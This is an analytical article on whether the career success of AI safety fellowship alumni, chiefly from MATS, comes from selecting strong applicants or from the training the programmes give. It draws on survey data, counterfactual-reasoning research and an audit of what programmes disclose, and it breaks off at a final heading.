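# Selection versus training effects in alignment fellowship outcomes

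## Alignment fellowships and the two explanations of their alumni's success

An alignment fellowship is a selective, fixed-term programme, usually lasting weeks to months, in which participants do mentored research or study in AI safety. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make those systems pursue the goals people intend. The fellowships recruit students, engineers and researchers from other subjects, and their organisers hope many will stay in the field.

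MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, reports on its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The success of an alignment fellowship's alumni has two possible explanations. The fellowship may have given participants something they needed to enter the field, or it may have admitted people who would have entered it anyway. Both can be true at once, and anyone who funds, runs, or gives up three months to attend one of these programmes has reason to ask how much of the success each explains.

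### What a fellowship provides

MATS is the main case here because it has published more about its fellows than most other programmes have. It began as SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In the call for its summer 2025 cohort, the name still stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *SERI MATS*. MATS used to call its participants "scholars" and now calls them "fellows".

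A fellow typically spends 12 weeks on one research project under a mentor, who is usually an established researcher at an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages between meetings. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly. The manager helps to scope projects and get stalled ones moving, and can also help with career advice, job applications and conference submissions (MATS, 2026). Fellows share an office, meals and housing with the rest of their cohort. They write a research plan during the program and present a poster to members of the wider AI safety community at a closing symposium.

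The funding is substantial for people early in their careers. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power for experiments, plus housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, it is offering $6,400 a month, with compute budgets of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. The length of the program also varies a little. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks and was the first since MATS moved to three cohorts a year to expand capacity.

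After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About three-quarters of fellows continue into it, and it accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in MATS. Admission to the extension is a second round of selection, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. If extension fellows have better careers than fellows who left after 12 weeks, the extra months may have helped them, or the reviewers may have picked well.

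Other programmes offer different parts of this package:

- AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects that the organisers have already chosen.
- BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course of 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks, with discussion groups of about eight.
- ARENA is a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London for about 30 people, with travel, food and housing covered but no stipend.
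- LASR Labs brings people to London for 13 weeks, pays them £15,000, and has each team of three or four write a research paper.
- Cambridge ERA:AI runs a paid ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge with tracks in technical safety, governance and technical governance.
- Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship with its own researchers as mentors and about $15,000 a month of compute per fellow.

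People move between these programmes. ARENA lists MATS and LASR Labs among the places its alumni went next, and BlueDot Impact offers to help its participants get into most of the programmes above. If someone takes a BlueDot course, then does ARENA, then MATS, and then gets a job at a safety organisation, all three programmes can count them as a success.

### Selection, training and the counterfactual

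The selection effect is the part of alumni success that comes from whom the fellowship admitted and would have occurred without the programme. The training effect is everything that attending the programme changes in a participant's career, including much that has nothing to do with learning.

Both definitions depend on the counterfactual of what would have happened to the same person had they not attended. This outcome cannot be observed, and comparing the person before and after the programme does not reveal it. A talented physicist who knew no machine learning in May and knows plenty in September has improved, but might have improved nearly as much by studying a textbook at home.

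Most fellows would otherwise have been working or studying. In a retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the programme, asked scholars what they would have done with the summer instead. Respondents could choose several answers. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have taught themselves, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. In the written replies, one scholar said they would have done an internship with the same mentor, but remotely and without achieving much. Another wrote: "I would be supporting ML capabilities research in a non-lead role." The first scholar was already on the way into the field and the second was arguably heading away from it, so the same 12 weeks could have changed the second scholar's career much more.

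The alternative may also be another fellowship. LASR Labs tells applicants that MATS, ERA and several others are similar programmes worth considering, and a strong candidate whom MATS turned away might well join one of them. "Without the programme" can therefore mean without that one programme or without any fellowships. Suppose that 80% of one programme's fellows enter the field, that 65% of them would have done so without that programme, and that only 40% would have done so without any fellowships. The programme then raised its fellows' chances by 15 percentage points, while the existence of fellowships raised them by 40. A donor deciding on one grant needs the 15-point estimate, and someone asking whether the field should have fellowships needs the 40-point one.

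### How attending could change a career

A fellowship can help its participants through at least five channels, and they are worth keeping apart because they call for different programmes.

The most obvious way a fellowship could help its alumni is by teaching them technical skills. ARENA participants build and train a small language model, then study reinforcement learning and methods for testing what a model can do. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS scholars in summer 2023 rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, where 10 meant a significant improvement over what they would otherwise have gained that summer. Thomas Larsen, a MATS alumnus now at the AI Futures Project, estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He would otherwise have taught himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory with some uses in alignment, because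 he liked maths. Both figures rely on participants' guesses about what they would have learned without the programme, and Larsen's comes from a page of testimonials that MATS uses to recruit, so they are better evidence that fellowships improve skills than of how much they do.

A fellowship also gives its participants a credential. LASR Labs openly promises applicants "a published result and evidence that you can do research". The paper is part of that evidence, and so is admission, since an employer can reasonably infer something about people from their acceptance to a competitive programme. Credentials make the selection and training effects easy to confuse. Suppose a programme selected people superbly, taught them nothing, and gave them a certificate. If employers hired them because of the certificate and would otherwise have overlooked them, the programme would have had a training effect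 in the sense used here, because attending changed what happened to them, even though strict selection gave the certificate its value. The selection effect includes only the success these people would have had without the certificate.

Fellowships also provide contacts and references. The typical summer 2023 scholar reported making 4.5 professional connections and meeting five potential collaborators, though the spread around each number was larger than the number itself, which suggests that a few scholars met many people. BlueDot Impact introduces promising participants to hiring managers. At Anthropic, the mentor works for a possible future employer and sees the fellow's work for four months, far longer than any interview. More than 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time. Some of them would surely have been hired through the ordinary application process, while others would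 have had no chance to show what they could do.

Contacts made at a fellowship can also help people start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, credits MATS with letting future co-founders get to know one another's work without committing to anything, and says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn already had a doctorate in machine learning and had done independent alignment research before attending. Selection alone might therefore explain why he works in the field, but his own account suggests that MATS had a large training effect on what he did there.

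The simplest way a fellowship can help is by funding time. A stipend lets a person do research for three months without another job, and the MATS extension can add up to a year. AI Safety Camp, whose stipends have been far smaller ($1,000 for a team member when it can raise the money), argues that stipends free young researchers from side jobs and also act as a commitment device. If money and time account for most of the benefit, a simple grant might help the same person nearly as much as a fellowship, for less money.

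Finally, a fellowship can change how committed people are to the field. Some become more committed. Robert Krzyzanowski, another MATS alumnus, says the research he produced there gave him the "confidence to continue switching into a full-time career", and Jay Bailey went home to Australia "fired up to keep working". But someone who spends 12 weeks on alignment research and finds it tedious may leave the field sooner than they would have otherwise. That would lower the placement rate (the share of alumni who work in AI safety at some later date), but it might still be a good outcome for the person.

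The channels overlap in any real career. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists understanding, a network, skills and a professional profile among the things GovAI's fellowships offer. Even a good measurement of the total training effect would not show which of these was responsible. It also would not show whether the field gained a researcher or one good candidate took a job from another, a problem called displacement.

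### Splitting the gap between attenders and non-attenders

The potential-outcomes framework from statistics defines the two effects precisely. For example, the outcome might be whether a person works in AI safety two years after the admission decision, coded as 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Y₁ is the person's outcome if they attend the programme, and Y₀ is their outcome if they do not. The programme's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, which equals 1 for someone it brought into the field, 0 for someone whose outcome it did not change, and −1 for someone it put off.

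Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person, so the effect on any individual stays unknown. Averages are more tractable. Three of them matter:

- A is the average of Y₁ among people who attended: the share of fellows who enter the field.
- C is the average of Y₀ among those same people: the share of fellows who would have entered without the programme.
- R is the average of Y₀ among people who did not attend: the share of them who enter.

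Anyone who can follow up the two groups can measure A and R. The gap between them splits as follows:

A − R = (A − C) + (C − R)

The equation holds for any numbers because C is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The first bracket is the training effect, which is the average effect of the programme on those who attended. The second is the contribution of selection, which is the difference the two groups would have shown without the programme. But C appears in both brackets, and nobody can observe it.

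Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows enter the field, compared with 30% of its rejected applicants, and that 65% of the fellows would have entered without the programme. The training effect is then 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. Selection accounts for the other 65 − 30 = 35 points of the 50-point gap, because the programme picked people who were already more likely to enter the field.

The 65% was an assumption. Other values fit the observed 80% and 30% equally well:

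| Fellows who would have entered anyway | Training effect | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 20 points |
| 65% | 15 points | 35 points |
| 80% | 0 points | 50 points |
| 85% | −5 points | 55 points |

In the first row, the programme selected applicants no better than chance but made those it admitted much more likely to enter the field. In the fourth, it selected very well but changed nobody's decision to enter. In the last, it made participants slightly less likely to enter. All five programmes would report the same placement rate and would find the same gap if they followed up their rejected applicants.

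The placement rate alone therefore barely constrains the training effect. With A at 80%, C could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the training effect could be anywhere from −20 to +80 points. Knowing R narrows this range only with a further assumption. If fellows would have done at least as well without the programme as rejected applicants did, C is at least 30% and the training effect is at most 50 points, the raw gap between A and R. That assumption seems safe for a programme that tries to choose the strongest candidates, but it doesn't set a lower limit on the training effect, which is what the interesting disagreements are about. None of the programmes described above has published outcomes for a comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so even the upper limit can't be calculated for them.

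The cost of adding a researcher to the field depends heavily on which explanation is right. The stipend and compute for a summer 2026 MATS fellow came to $27,000, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. At an 80% placement rate, that is about $34,000 per alumnus in the field. If training raised the placement rate by 50 percentage points, the cost would be $54,000 for each person who would not otherwise have been in the field. If it raised the rate by 15 points, the cost would be $180,000. Any of these sums might be worth paying for a good researcher, but a funder should want to know which is correct.

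The size of the selection component also depends on the comparison group. If the example compared fellows with all recent machine learning graduates, of whom perhaps 2% enter AI safety, instead of with rejected applicants, the gap would grow to 78 percentage points, with 63 due to selection. If it used near-miss applicants, who fell just below the programme's cutoff, and 60% of them entered the field, the gap would shrink to 20 points, with 5 due to selection. The training effect is 15 points in every case because it depends only on what the fellows did and what they would have done without the programme. The raw gap therefore gets closer to the training effect as the comparison group becomes more similar to the fellows.

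### A programme can select well and train well

Selection and training are separate terms in the equation, and a larger value for one does not require a smaller value for the other. Evidence of careful selection is therefore not evidence against training, though people sometimes argue as if it were. The programmes say they aim to do both. ARENA's stated goals include finding high-quality participants, teaching them, integrating them into the community and speeding their move into the field. MATS likewise aims to identify promising people, develop them and connect them with employers and mentors.

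Selection may make the training work better. Rocket and colleagues argued that mentors' time was MATS's scarcest resource, and that most of the programme's expected impact would come from developing the most promising scholars. If an hour with a senior researcher helps a strong student more than a weak one, stricter admissions raise the training effect. Many people think about doctoral supervision this way, and it is plausible here.

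Success is usually counted as entering the field, a yes-or-no outcome, so the training effect has a limit. If a programme admits people who are 95% certain to enter anyway, it can raise their chances by at most 5 percentage points, however good its mentors are. On this measure, choosing the people most likely to succeed can therefore conflict with choosing those the programme would help most. Both MATS and ARENA make some allowance for applicants they could help more. MATS says that it welcomes people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and ARENA asks applicants how they expect the programme to help them.

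A programme's effect on the quality of a person's research has no such limit. Someone who was almost certain to enter the field could still become a much better researcher, choose a better problem, or found an organisation. So a small effect on entry would not prove that a programme achieved little, but the case for the programme would have to rest on other outcomes, which are harder to measure than job titles.

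### The average fellow and the marginal fellow

The 15 points in the example are an average over everyone who attended, and very different programmes can have the same average. In two invented versions of a programme, the admissions panel's ranking divides 100 fellows into a stronger half and a weaker half. In the first version, the programme raises the share of the stronger half who enter the field from 90% to 95%, and the share of the weaker half from 40% to 65%. In the second, it raises the stronger half's share from 70% to 95% and the weaker half's from 60% to 65%. In both, 80% of fellows enter the field and 65% would have entered without the programme, so the average effect is 15 points.

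The two versions have opposite implications for growth. If ten extra fellows would resemble the weaker half, ten more places would yield two or three additional entrants in the first version and at most one in the second. This is the effect on the marginal fellow, the person who gets in only because the programme has one more place. A funder needs the marginal effect to decide whether to expand a programme, and the average effect to decide whether to keep it open. MATS's move to three cohorts a year makes the marginal effect relevant now.

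Some ways of measuring a training effect capture only one of these quantities. Comparing the last people admitted with the first people rejected estimates the effect for applicants near the cutoff, but provides little information about the strongest fellows. That omission could be serious if Rocket and colleagues are right that a few people account for most of the impact, though it is less serious if the strongest fellows would have succeeded anyway. Both views are common among people who think about these programmes. The equation cannot settle which is right, because the answer depends on how Y₀ varies across fellows, and nobody observes Y₀.

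### Sooner, or only because of the programme

A fellowship may also accelerate people who would have entered the field anyway, so that they reach a role or result sooner. This acceleration is part of the training effect, and some organisers treat it as a large part of their purpose. The second A in ARENA stands for Accelerator, and MATS's summer 2026 announcement described its alumni as fellows the programme had "accelerated".

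When a fellowship accelerates entry into the field, its measured effect depends on when the follow-up takes place. If all 15 of the additional entrants in the example would have entered two years later without the programme, then after one year 80% of fellows are in the field, compared with 65% without the programme, an effect of 15 points. After four years, both figures are 80% and the measured effect is zero. Both measurements are correct. The programme added two years of work from each of 15 people, or 30 person-years per hundred fellows. If those 15 would never have entered otherwise, and each stayed for ten years, it would have added 150 person-years.

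A fellowship can also slow people down. Someone who could have taken a research job in June but instead spends 12 weeks as a fellow and another year on the extension may start that job later. This is a loss if their work as a fellow was worth less than the work they would have done in the job.

The value of getting someone into the field sooner depends on how much time one thinks the field has. Cambridge ERA:AI tells its applicants that the next two to three years could be critical for reducing the risks. On a three-year horizon, bringing someone in two years early gains two-thirds as much working time as bringing in someone who would never have joined. Over a thirty-year career, it gains about one-fifteenth as much.

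## What MATS alumni say in surveys

MATS has published results from two surveys of its alumni, from 2024 and 2025. Such surveys can estimate the placement rate (A in the equation above), though the estimate depends on who responds. They can also try to estimate C by asking alumni what would have happened without the programme. This depends on whether people can answer such a question, which evaluators of other programmes have tested.

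### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It published the results that October. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One respondent was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

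It is debatable whether the independent researchers belong in the placement rate. If only jobs and internships count, the rate among respondents falls from 78% to 49%. One respondent had about ten project ideas and wanted to pursue them alone. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years now" and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Across the whole sample, 39% said job recommendations would help them.

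The survey also found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. MATS asked those who got past the first round how the programme had contributed to their progress. Among them, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had provided career capital that an employer could recognise, and only 8% said it had not contributed. The 8% is weaker evidence of a training effect than it looks, because the question left out alumni who never got past a first interview.

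Sixty-eight percent of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That is presumably 78% of those who answered the question, since 78% of all respondents would be more than the about 49 people who had published.

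The wording also makes the 78% hard to interpret. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their paper depended on MATS can honestly choose "possibly", and the total counts them together with people who are nearly certain. A fellow who spends a summer writing a paper with a MATS mentor will also naturally say that it depended on MATS, even though they might have written a different paper elsewhere.

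Far fewer alumni said MATS had sped up their publication. Ten percent said it had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Eight percent said it had made the publication's quality "much higher".

Some of the answers suggest that alumni found these questions difficult. One alum who had organised two conferences reported that probably no version of this would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers contradict each other if they refer to the same conference, though they may refer to different ones.

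MATS also asked whether the programme had made any of the reported outcomes worse. Many respondents said no. Most of the complaints that MATS published concern what people gave up to attend:

- One would probably have spent more time learning to code.
- One might have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder.
- One had left a PhD for a while to do unrelated work, which slightly affected relations with the supervisor.
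- One found that preparing a research proposal and a five-minute talk took a good deal of time away from research.
- One would rather have attended in 2024 than in 2023, having since learned more machine learning at ARENA, and worried that attending once had spoiled the chance of attending again.

In two other answers, alumni described a change of direction. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was a good one. Another called the experience "slightly negative". It left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement, though they wondered whether this was a useful realisation. If that person eventually left the field because of MATS, the programme's effect on them was −1 in the notation above. Surveys are most likely to miss people like this, since someone who has left the field has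 little reason to respond.

### Alumni who did not respond

If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 did not respond. MATS knew of 56 people in the field. The placement rate was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 nonrespondents were in the field, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the nonrespondents.

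Both extremes are implausible, but the placement rates between them would still describe very different programmes. The rate was 57% if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, and 68% if 60% of them were in it. The true figure was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field tend to ignore surveys about it, though some non-respondents were surely working in alignment and too busy to reply.

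A correction MATS made to its results gives a small hint about the alumni who did not respond. Only one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities, but two more alumni who did such work first responded in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Survey researchers often use late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond. These two cases do not reveal much, however, because several other alumni also responded late and MATS did not say what they were doing.

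Looking up where alumni work would avoid the problem of survey nonresponse. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that it was researching where each one had ended up, that this information was usually public, and that it would share the results separately.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and later analysed the answers as part of a review of its admissions process. MATS reports that 123 people responded. The analysis covers the 106 whose most recent cohort was the fourth or later, because MATS has application data only for them. MATS put the total number of fellows at 446 a few months later. If the survey went to all of them, about 28% responded. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the survey would not show how many of the other fellows did.

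The table gives outcomes by cohort. It combines the two subgroups that MATS lists for most cohorts (such as 7.0 and 7.1) because several subgroups contain only a handful of people.

| Cohort | Respondents | Any publication since | Top-tier conference paper | Funding since | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
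| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 10 | 100% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% | 100% | 78% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% | 93% | 73% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% | 97% | 94% |

The last two columns are hard to believe. In total, they put 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI), so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. It is unlikely that three-quarters of the respondents belong in both, although someone on a safety team at Anthropic might reasonably count as both. MATS's written summary of the same survey gives a much lower figure for AI safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more of each cohort. Either one of the two figures is wrong or they use different definitions, and neither is reliable as a placement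 rate until MATS explains the difference.

The publication and funding columns are more believable, but they mainly reflect how long ago people attended. The eighth cohort ran in summer 2025, and the survey reached its fellows during the programme or within weeks of it, when they had hardly had time to publish. The fall from 73% to 36% therefore doesn't show that the eighth cohort was weaker than the seventh. The older cohorts also have very few respondents, and people who still answer MATS's emails two years later may well be the ones who succeeded in research.

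MATS also asked alumni how the programme had contributed to their outcomes:

| Mechanism | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

In MATS's own counts, more alumni named skill development than any other mechanism. Yet MATS wrote in its summary that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often than networks or credentials. That is correct only if the résumé, connections and references are added together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. This comparison depends on how MATS divided the options, since it offered three for networks and credentials and only one for skill. Splitting skill into coding, research judgement and writing might have reversed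 the result.

Alumni appear to have named skill about as often as a stronger résumé, with connections and references not far behind. The 2024 survey also put skill first, at 49%, compared with 38% for career capital. Neither survey supports the idea that alumni see MATS mainly as a credential. But counting mentions doesn't show how much each mechanism mattered, because a reference that got someone hired counts the same as a slight improvement in their Python skills.

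### The 80% claim and what MATS has published since

While recruiting for summer 2026, MATS announced that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Another version of the announcement limited both figures to alumni who graduated before 2025. MATS's home page gives a more recent figure of 75% for alumni working in the field, which may be lower because it includes recent graduates who have had less time to find a job.

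MATS did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at 80%. The number is better evidence than either survey if MATS looked up each alumnus, as it promised in 2024, but it has the same non-response problem if it comes from survey answers. For 80% of the 157 alumni of the first four programmes to be in the field, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents (82%) would have to be, which is slightly more than the 78% among those who responded. That is possible, especially since people had more time to find jobs after 2024, but it would mean that non-respondents were not less likely to be in the field, as is usually feared.

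MATS does not appear to have published a fuller impact analysis since October 2024, though it says it wants one. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst is to build a reliable record of fellows' careers and estimate what an additional fellow or mentor is worth. MATS wants to measure "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts". This is the right standard, but neither the 80% nor the surveys can meet it. The start date was no later than 1 December 2026, so results are probably some way off.

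### Can participants judge what would have happened without a programme?

The surveys' only evidence about C is what alumni believe would have happened to them without MATS. If those beliefs were accurate, many programmes could measure their training effects with a questionnaire alone, without a comparison group.

Economists have used randomised experiments to test whether participants can judge how much a programme helped them. The people randomly left out show what would have happened to those admitted, so researchers can compare the measured effect with what participants believe. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) did this for three American employment and welfare programmes in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* Participants' opinions had essentially no relationship to the estimated effects in two of the programmes and a modest positive relationship in the third. They conclude overall that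 there is "little reason for confidence" in analyses based on the usual survey questions.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012), an earlier presentation of the work, describes the largest of the three, a federal job-training programme. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers randomly chose which applicants to admit at 16 sites and followed their earnings. They also asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at one.

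| Group | Said the programme helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | $379 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | $236 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | $463 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | $295 |

Only the gain for adult women is clearly different from zero. The programme may well have reduced young men's earnings, but young men were slightly more likely than adult women to say it had helped.

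Four groups are too few to settle the matter, so Smith and colleagues also looked within them. They used the experiment to predict the programme's effect on each participant from characteristics recorded beforehand. Participants with larger predicted effects were no more likely to say the programme had helped. Smith and colleagues also estimated effects by comparing participants with non-participants at the same rank in the earnings distribution. The relationship between these estimates and participants' opinions was strongly positive for adult women, absent for adult men, and negative for both groups of young people.

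Smith and colleagues propose that participants act as "lay scientists" when they judge a programme's effect. It is hard to imagine one's life without the programme, so they use something easier to observe, such as whether they now have a good job, whether their situation has improved since they joined, or how much the programme gave them. In the job-training data, current earnings and employment predicted participants' opinions well, and so did the type of training they had received.

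This is a serious problem for the MATS surveys. One programme in the earlier table selected very well but changed nobody's decision to enter the field. Eighty percent of its alumni would still be in the field, and most of them would be doing better than before they attended. They would also have been through an intensive programme that gave them housing, food and a mentor. If alumni judge by those signs, most will report that the programme helped. Good selection could therefore produce the same positive answers as good training, and the question meant to separate the two would fail to do so.

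Researchers might judge a program's effect on themselves better than job-training participants do, since their work involves reasoning about causes. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, tested something close to this on 81 graduate students in education. All of them rated their current research ability on a seven-point scale. A random half then rated what their ability had been just before they started their degree, and the other half rated what it would be now if they had never joined the university.

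The average rating was 3.17 for ability before the degree and 3.10 for what ability would have been without it. The second figure should have been higher, because most people learn something in two and a half years wherever they are. The students seem to have answered the hypothetical question by remembering where they started. If so, they credited the university with everything they had learned since, including what they would have learned anyway. The groups were small and the students had volunteered, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of one in the expected direction. The summer 2023 scholars who rated how much MATS had improved their technical skills answered much the same kind of question.

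There is some evidence that people can estimate their own counterfactuals. In experiments by the evaluation researchers Mueller, Gaus and Rech, participants' estimates agreed modestly with the answers of a control group. But as Lam and Valencia point out, the participants in one experiment had looked at a web page about climate-friendly shopping for ten minutes, and those in another had watched a half-hour documentary on organic food. Almost nothing else can change in half an hour, so participants could answer correctly by remembering what they thought beforehand. That shortcut gives the wrong answer after a 12-week fellowship and a year or two of career, because other things have changed too.

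MATS calls its 2025 survey evidence about the "upper-bound" of its impact. That may hold for placement, because successful alumni are more likely to respond, but it does not hold for alumni's beliefs about what caused their outcomes. Experiments have found that people sometimes give programmes too little credit and sometimes too much.

*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2016) surveyed entrants in a business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. The winners overestimated how much winning had improved their chances of running a business and helped their firms grow. Their answers also did not identify which groups had benefited most.

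*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite error in Nairobi. It evaluated two programmes for women aged 18 and 19 in three of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. One offered training, equipment and mentoring to start a small franchise business, and the other offered a cash grant. The franchise programme raised self-employment by 11.9 percentage points, but participants' estimates of their own chances of being self-employed without it were so high that they implied it had reduced self-employment. Women who had learned to run a business may have struggled to remember not knowing how, or may have preferred to credit themselves.

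MATS alumni could easily make this mistake too. A researcher who is now good at alignment may find it obvious that they would have become good at it without MATS.

In the Nairobi study, Brudevold-Newman and colleagues also found a question that worked much better. They asked each woman to imagine 100 women like her who had applied and been turned down, and to say how many were now running a business. They then asked the same about 100 who had been admitted. The average difference between the two answers was 12.3 points for the franchise programme, almost exactly the measured effect. For the cash grant, the difference was 10.6 points and the measured effect was 12.9. The women were somewhat wrong about how common self-employment was in both groups, but subtracting one answer from the other removed much of that error.

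MATS could easily ask its alumni the same two questions: of 100 applicants like you who were admitted, how many now work in AI safety, and of 100 like you who were turned down, how many do? The answers might be less accurate than in Nairobi, where the women came from the same few neighbourhoods as those who had been turned down and could have seen how those women were doing. MATS alumni know their own cohort well but may not know many rejected applicants.

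The wording of a question may also affect how well people judge a programme's effect on them. Participants' opinions bore some relation to actual effects in only one American programme, a welfare reform in Connecticut. Its survey asked people whether they had gone to work sooner than they otherwise would have. Smith and colleagues suspect that this more precise wording explains the better result, though they stress that they have studied only three programmes. MATS asked a similar question about how many months it had saved on a publication. If any of its self-reported effects deserve some trust, it is probably these time savings, which are much smaller than the effect suggested by the 78% who said their publication might not have happened without MATS.

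Alumni can report what happened at MATS more reliably than what would have happened without it. They know whether a mentor wrote them a reference and whether they met a co-founder or collaborator there. Of the 2024 respondents, 63% said they had met a collaborator. These facts show that the programme provided something that could have changed a career, but not how many of these people would have found another reference or collaborator without it.

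### Willingness to attend unpaid

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have been willing to attend MATS without a stipend. This can be read as evidence of selection, because people who would give up months of pay to do alignment research are evidently committed to it, and committed people tend to enter a field with or without a fellowship.

A fellow's willingness to work for nothing fits a large training effect equally well, because they might expect the programme to transform their career. Many people pay to attend university, and few would conclude from this that university does nothing for them. One fellow might be willing because they decided years ago to work on alignment, have savings, and would have spent the summer on the same research at home. MATS would have made little difference to whether they entered the field. Another might be a software engineer who would have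 paid to get in because they see no other way into the field, and MATS may have been decisive in whether they entered it.

Some alumni may also have wanted a summer in Berkeley among people who shared their interests. Others may have been able to afford to go unpaid because they were students with few expenses, or because they assumed MATS would still cover housing and food. Alumni answered the question after the programme, when they already knew how it had turned out for them. A fellow who had just got a good job might be more willing to forgo the stipend than the same person would have been when applying.

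The 30% is therefore very weak evidence about selection in either direction. It would be informative only if we knew whether people who were willing to go unpaid would have been more likely to enter the field without MATS, which is again unobserved.

This result is more useful as evidence about the stipend. For three in ten respondents, the stipend was not what made attending possible, so the funded-time channel probably matters less for them than for the rest. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter after summer 2023 because alumni had often said they would have come for less than they received, which that summer was $4,800 a month. A lower stipend can also change who applies by deterring people who cannot afford a summer on less money, some of whom may have no other way into the field.

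## Placement claims across programmes and surveys of the whole field

MATS states how many alumni answered its 2024 survey, and few other programmes do even that. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their results, including MATS and the six listed with it earlier. She used AI to search their material and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

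| What a programme could publish | Programmes that do |
|---|---|
| Outcomes for any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

The first row matters most for separating selection from training. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied only on asking participants what it was, a method Smith and colleagues found very unreliable.

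Thomas-Walters also thought that the programmes with the most money disclosed the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and advertises a success rate without defining success. Kairos, which runs the mentorship programme SPAR, has raised $50 million, and by her account the evidence used to support that fundraising was a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

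This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and some of them don't fit. BlueDot has published a fairly careful study of its 2022 alignment course. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that MATS is the best funded of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. Kidd also gave a simpler explanation for AI Safety Camp's openness, which was that its fundraising had mostly failed, so it had a reason to commission a review and the richer programmes did not.

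Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programmes, has made several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but never published them. The zero in the first row therefore covers only public evidence, and the funder may know more. But Kidd didn't say whether those studies used a comparison group, and a funder can choose between grants without one.

The audit has already prompted some disclosure. ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for non-respondents and a full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group, though ML4Good hopes to add one for its next cohort.

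### What counts as a placement

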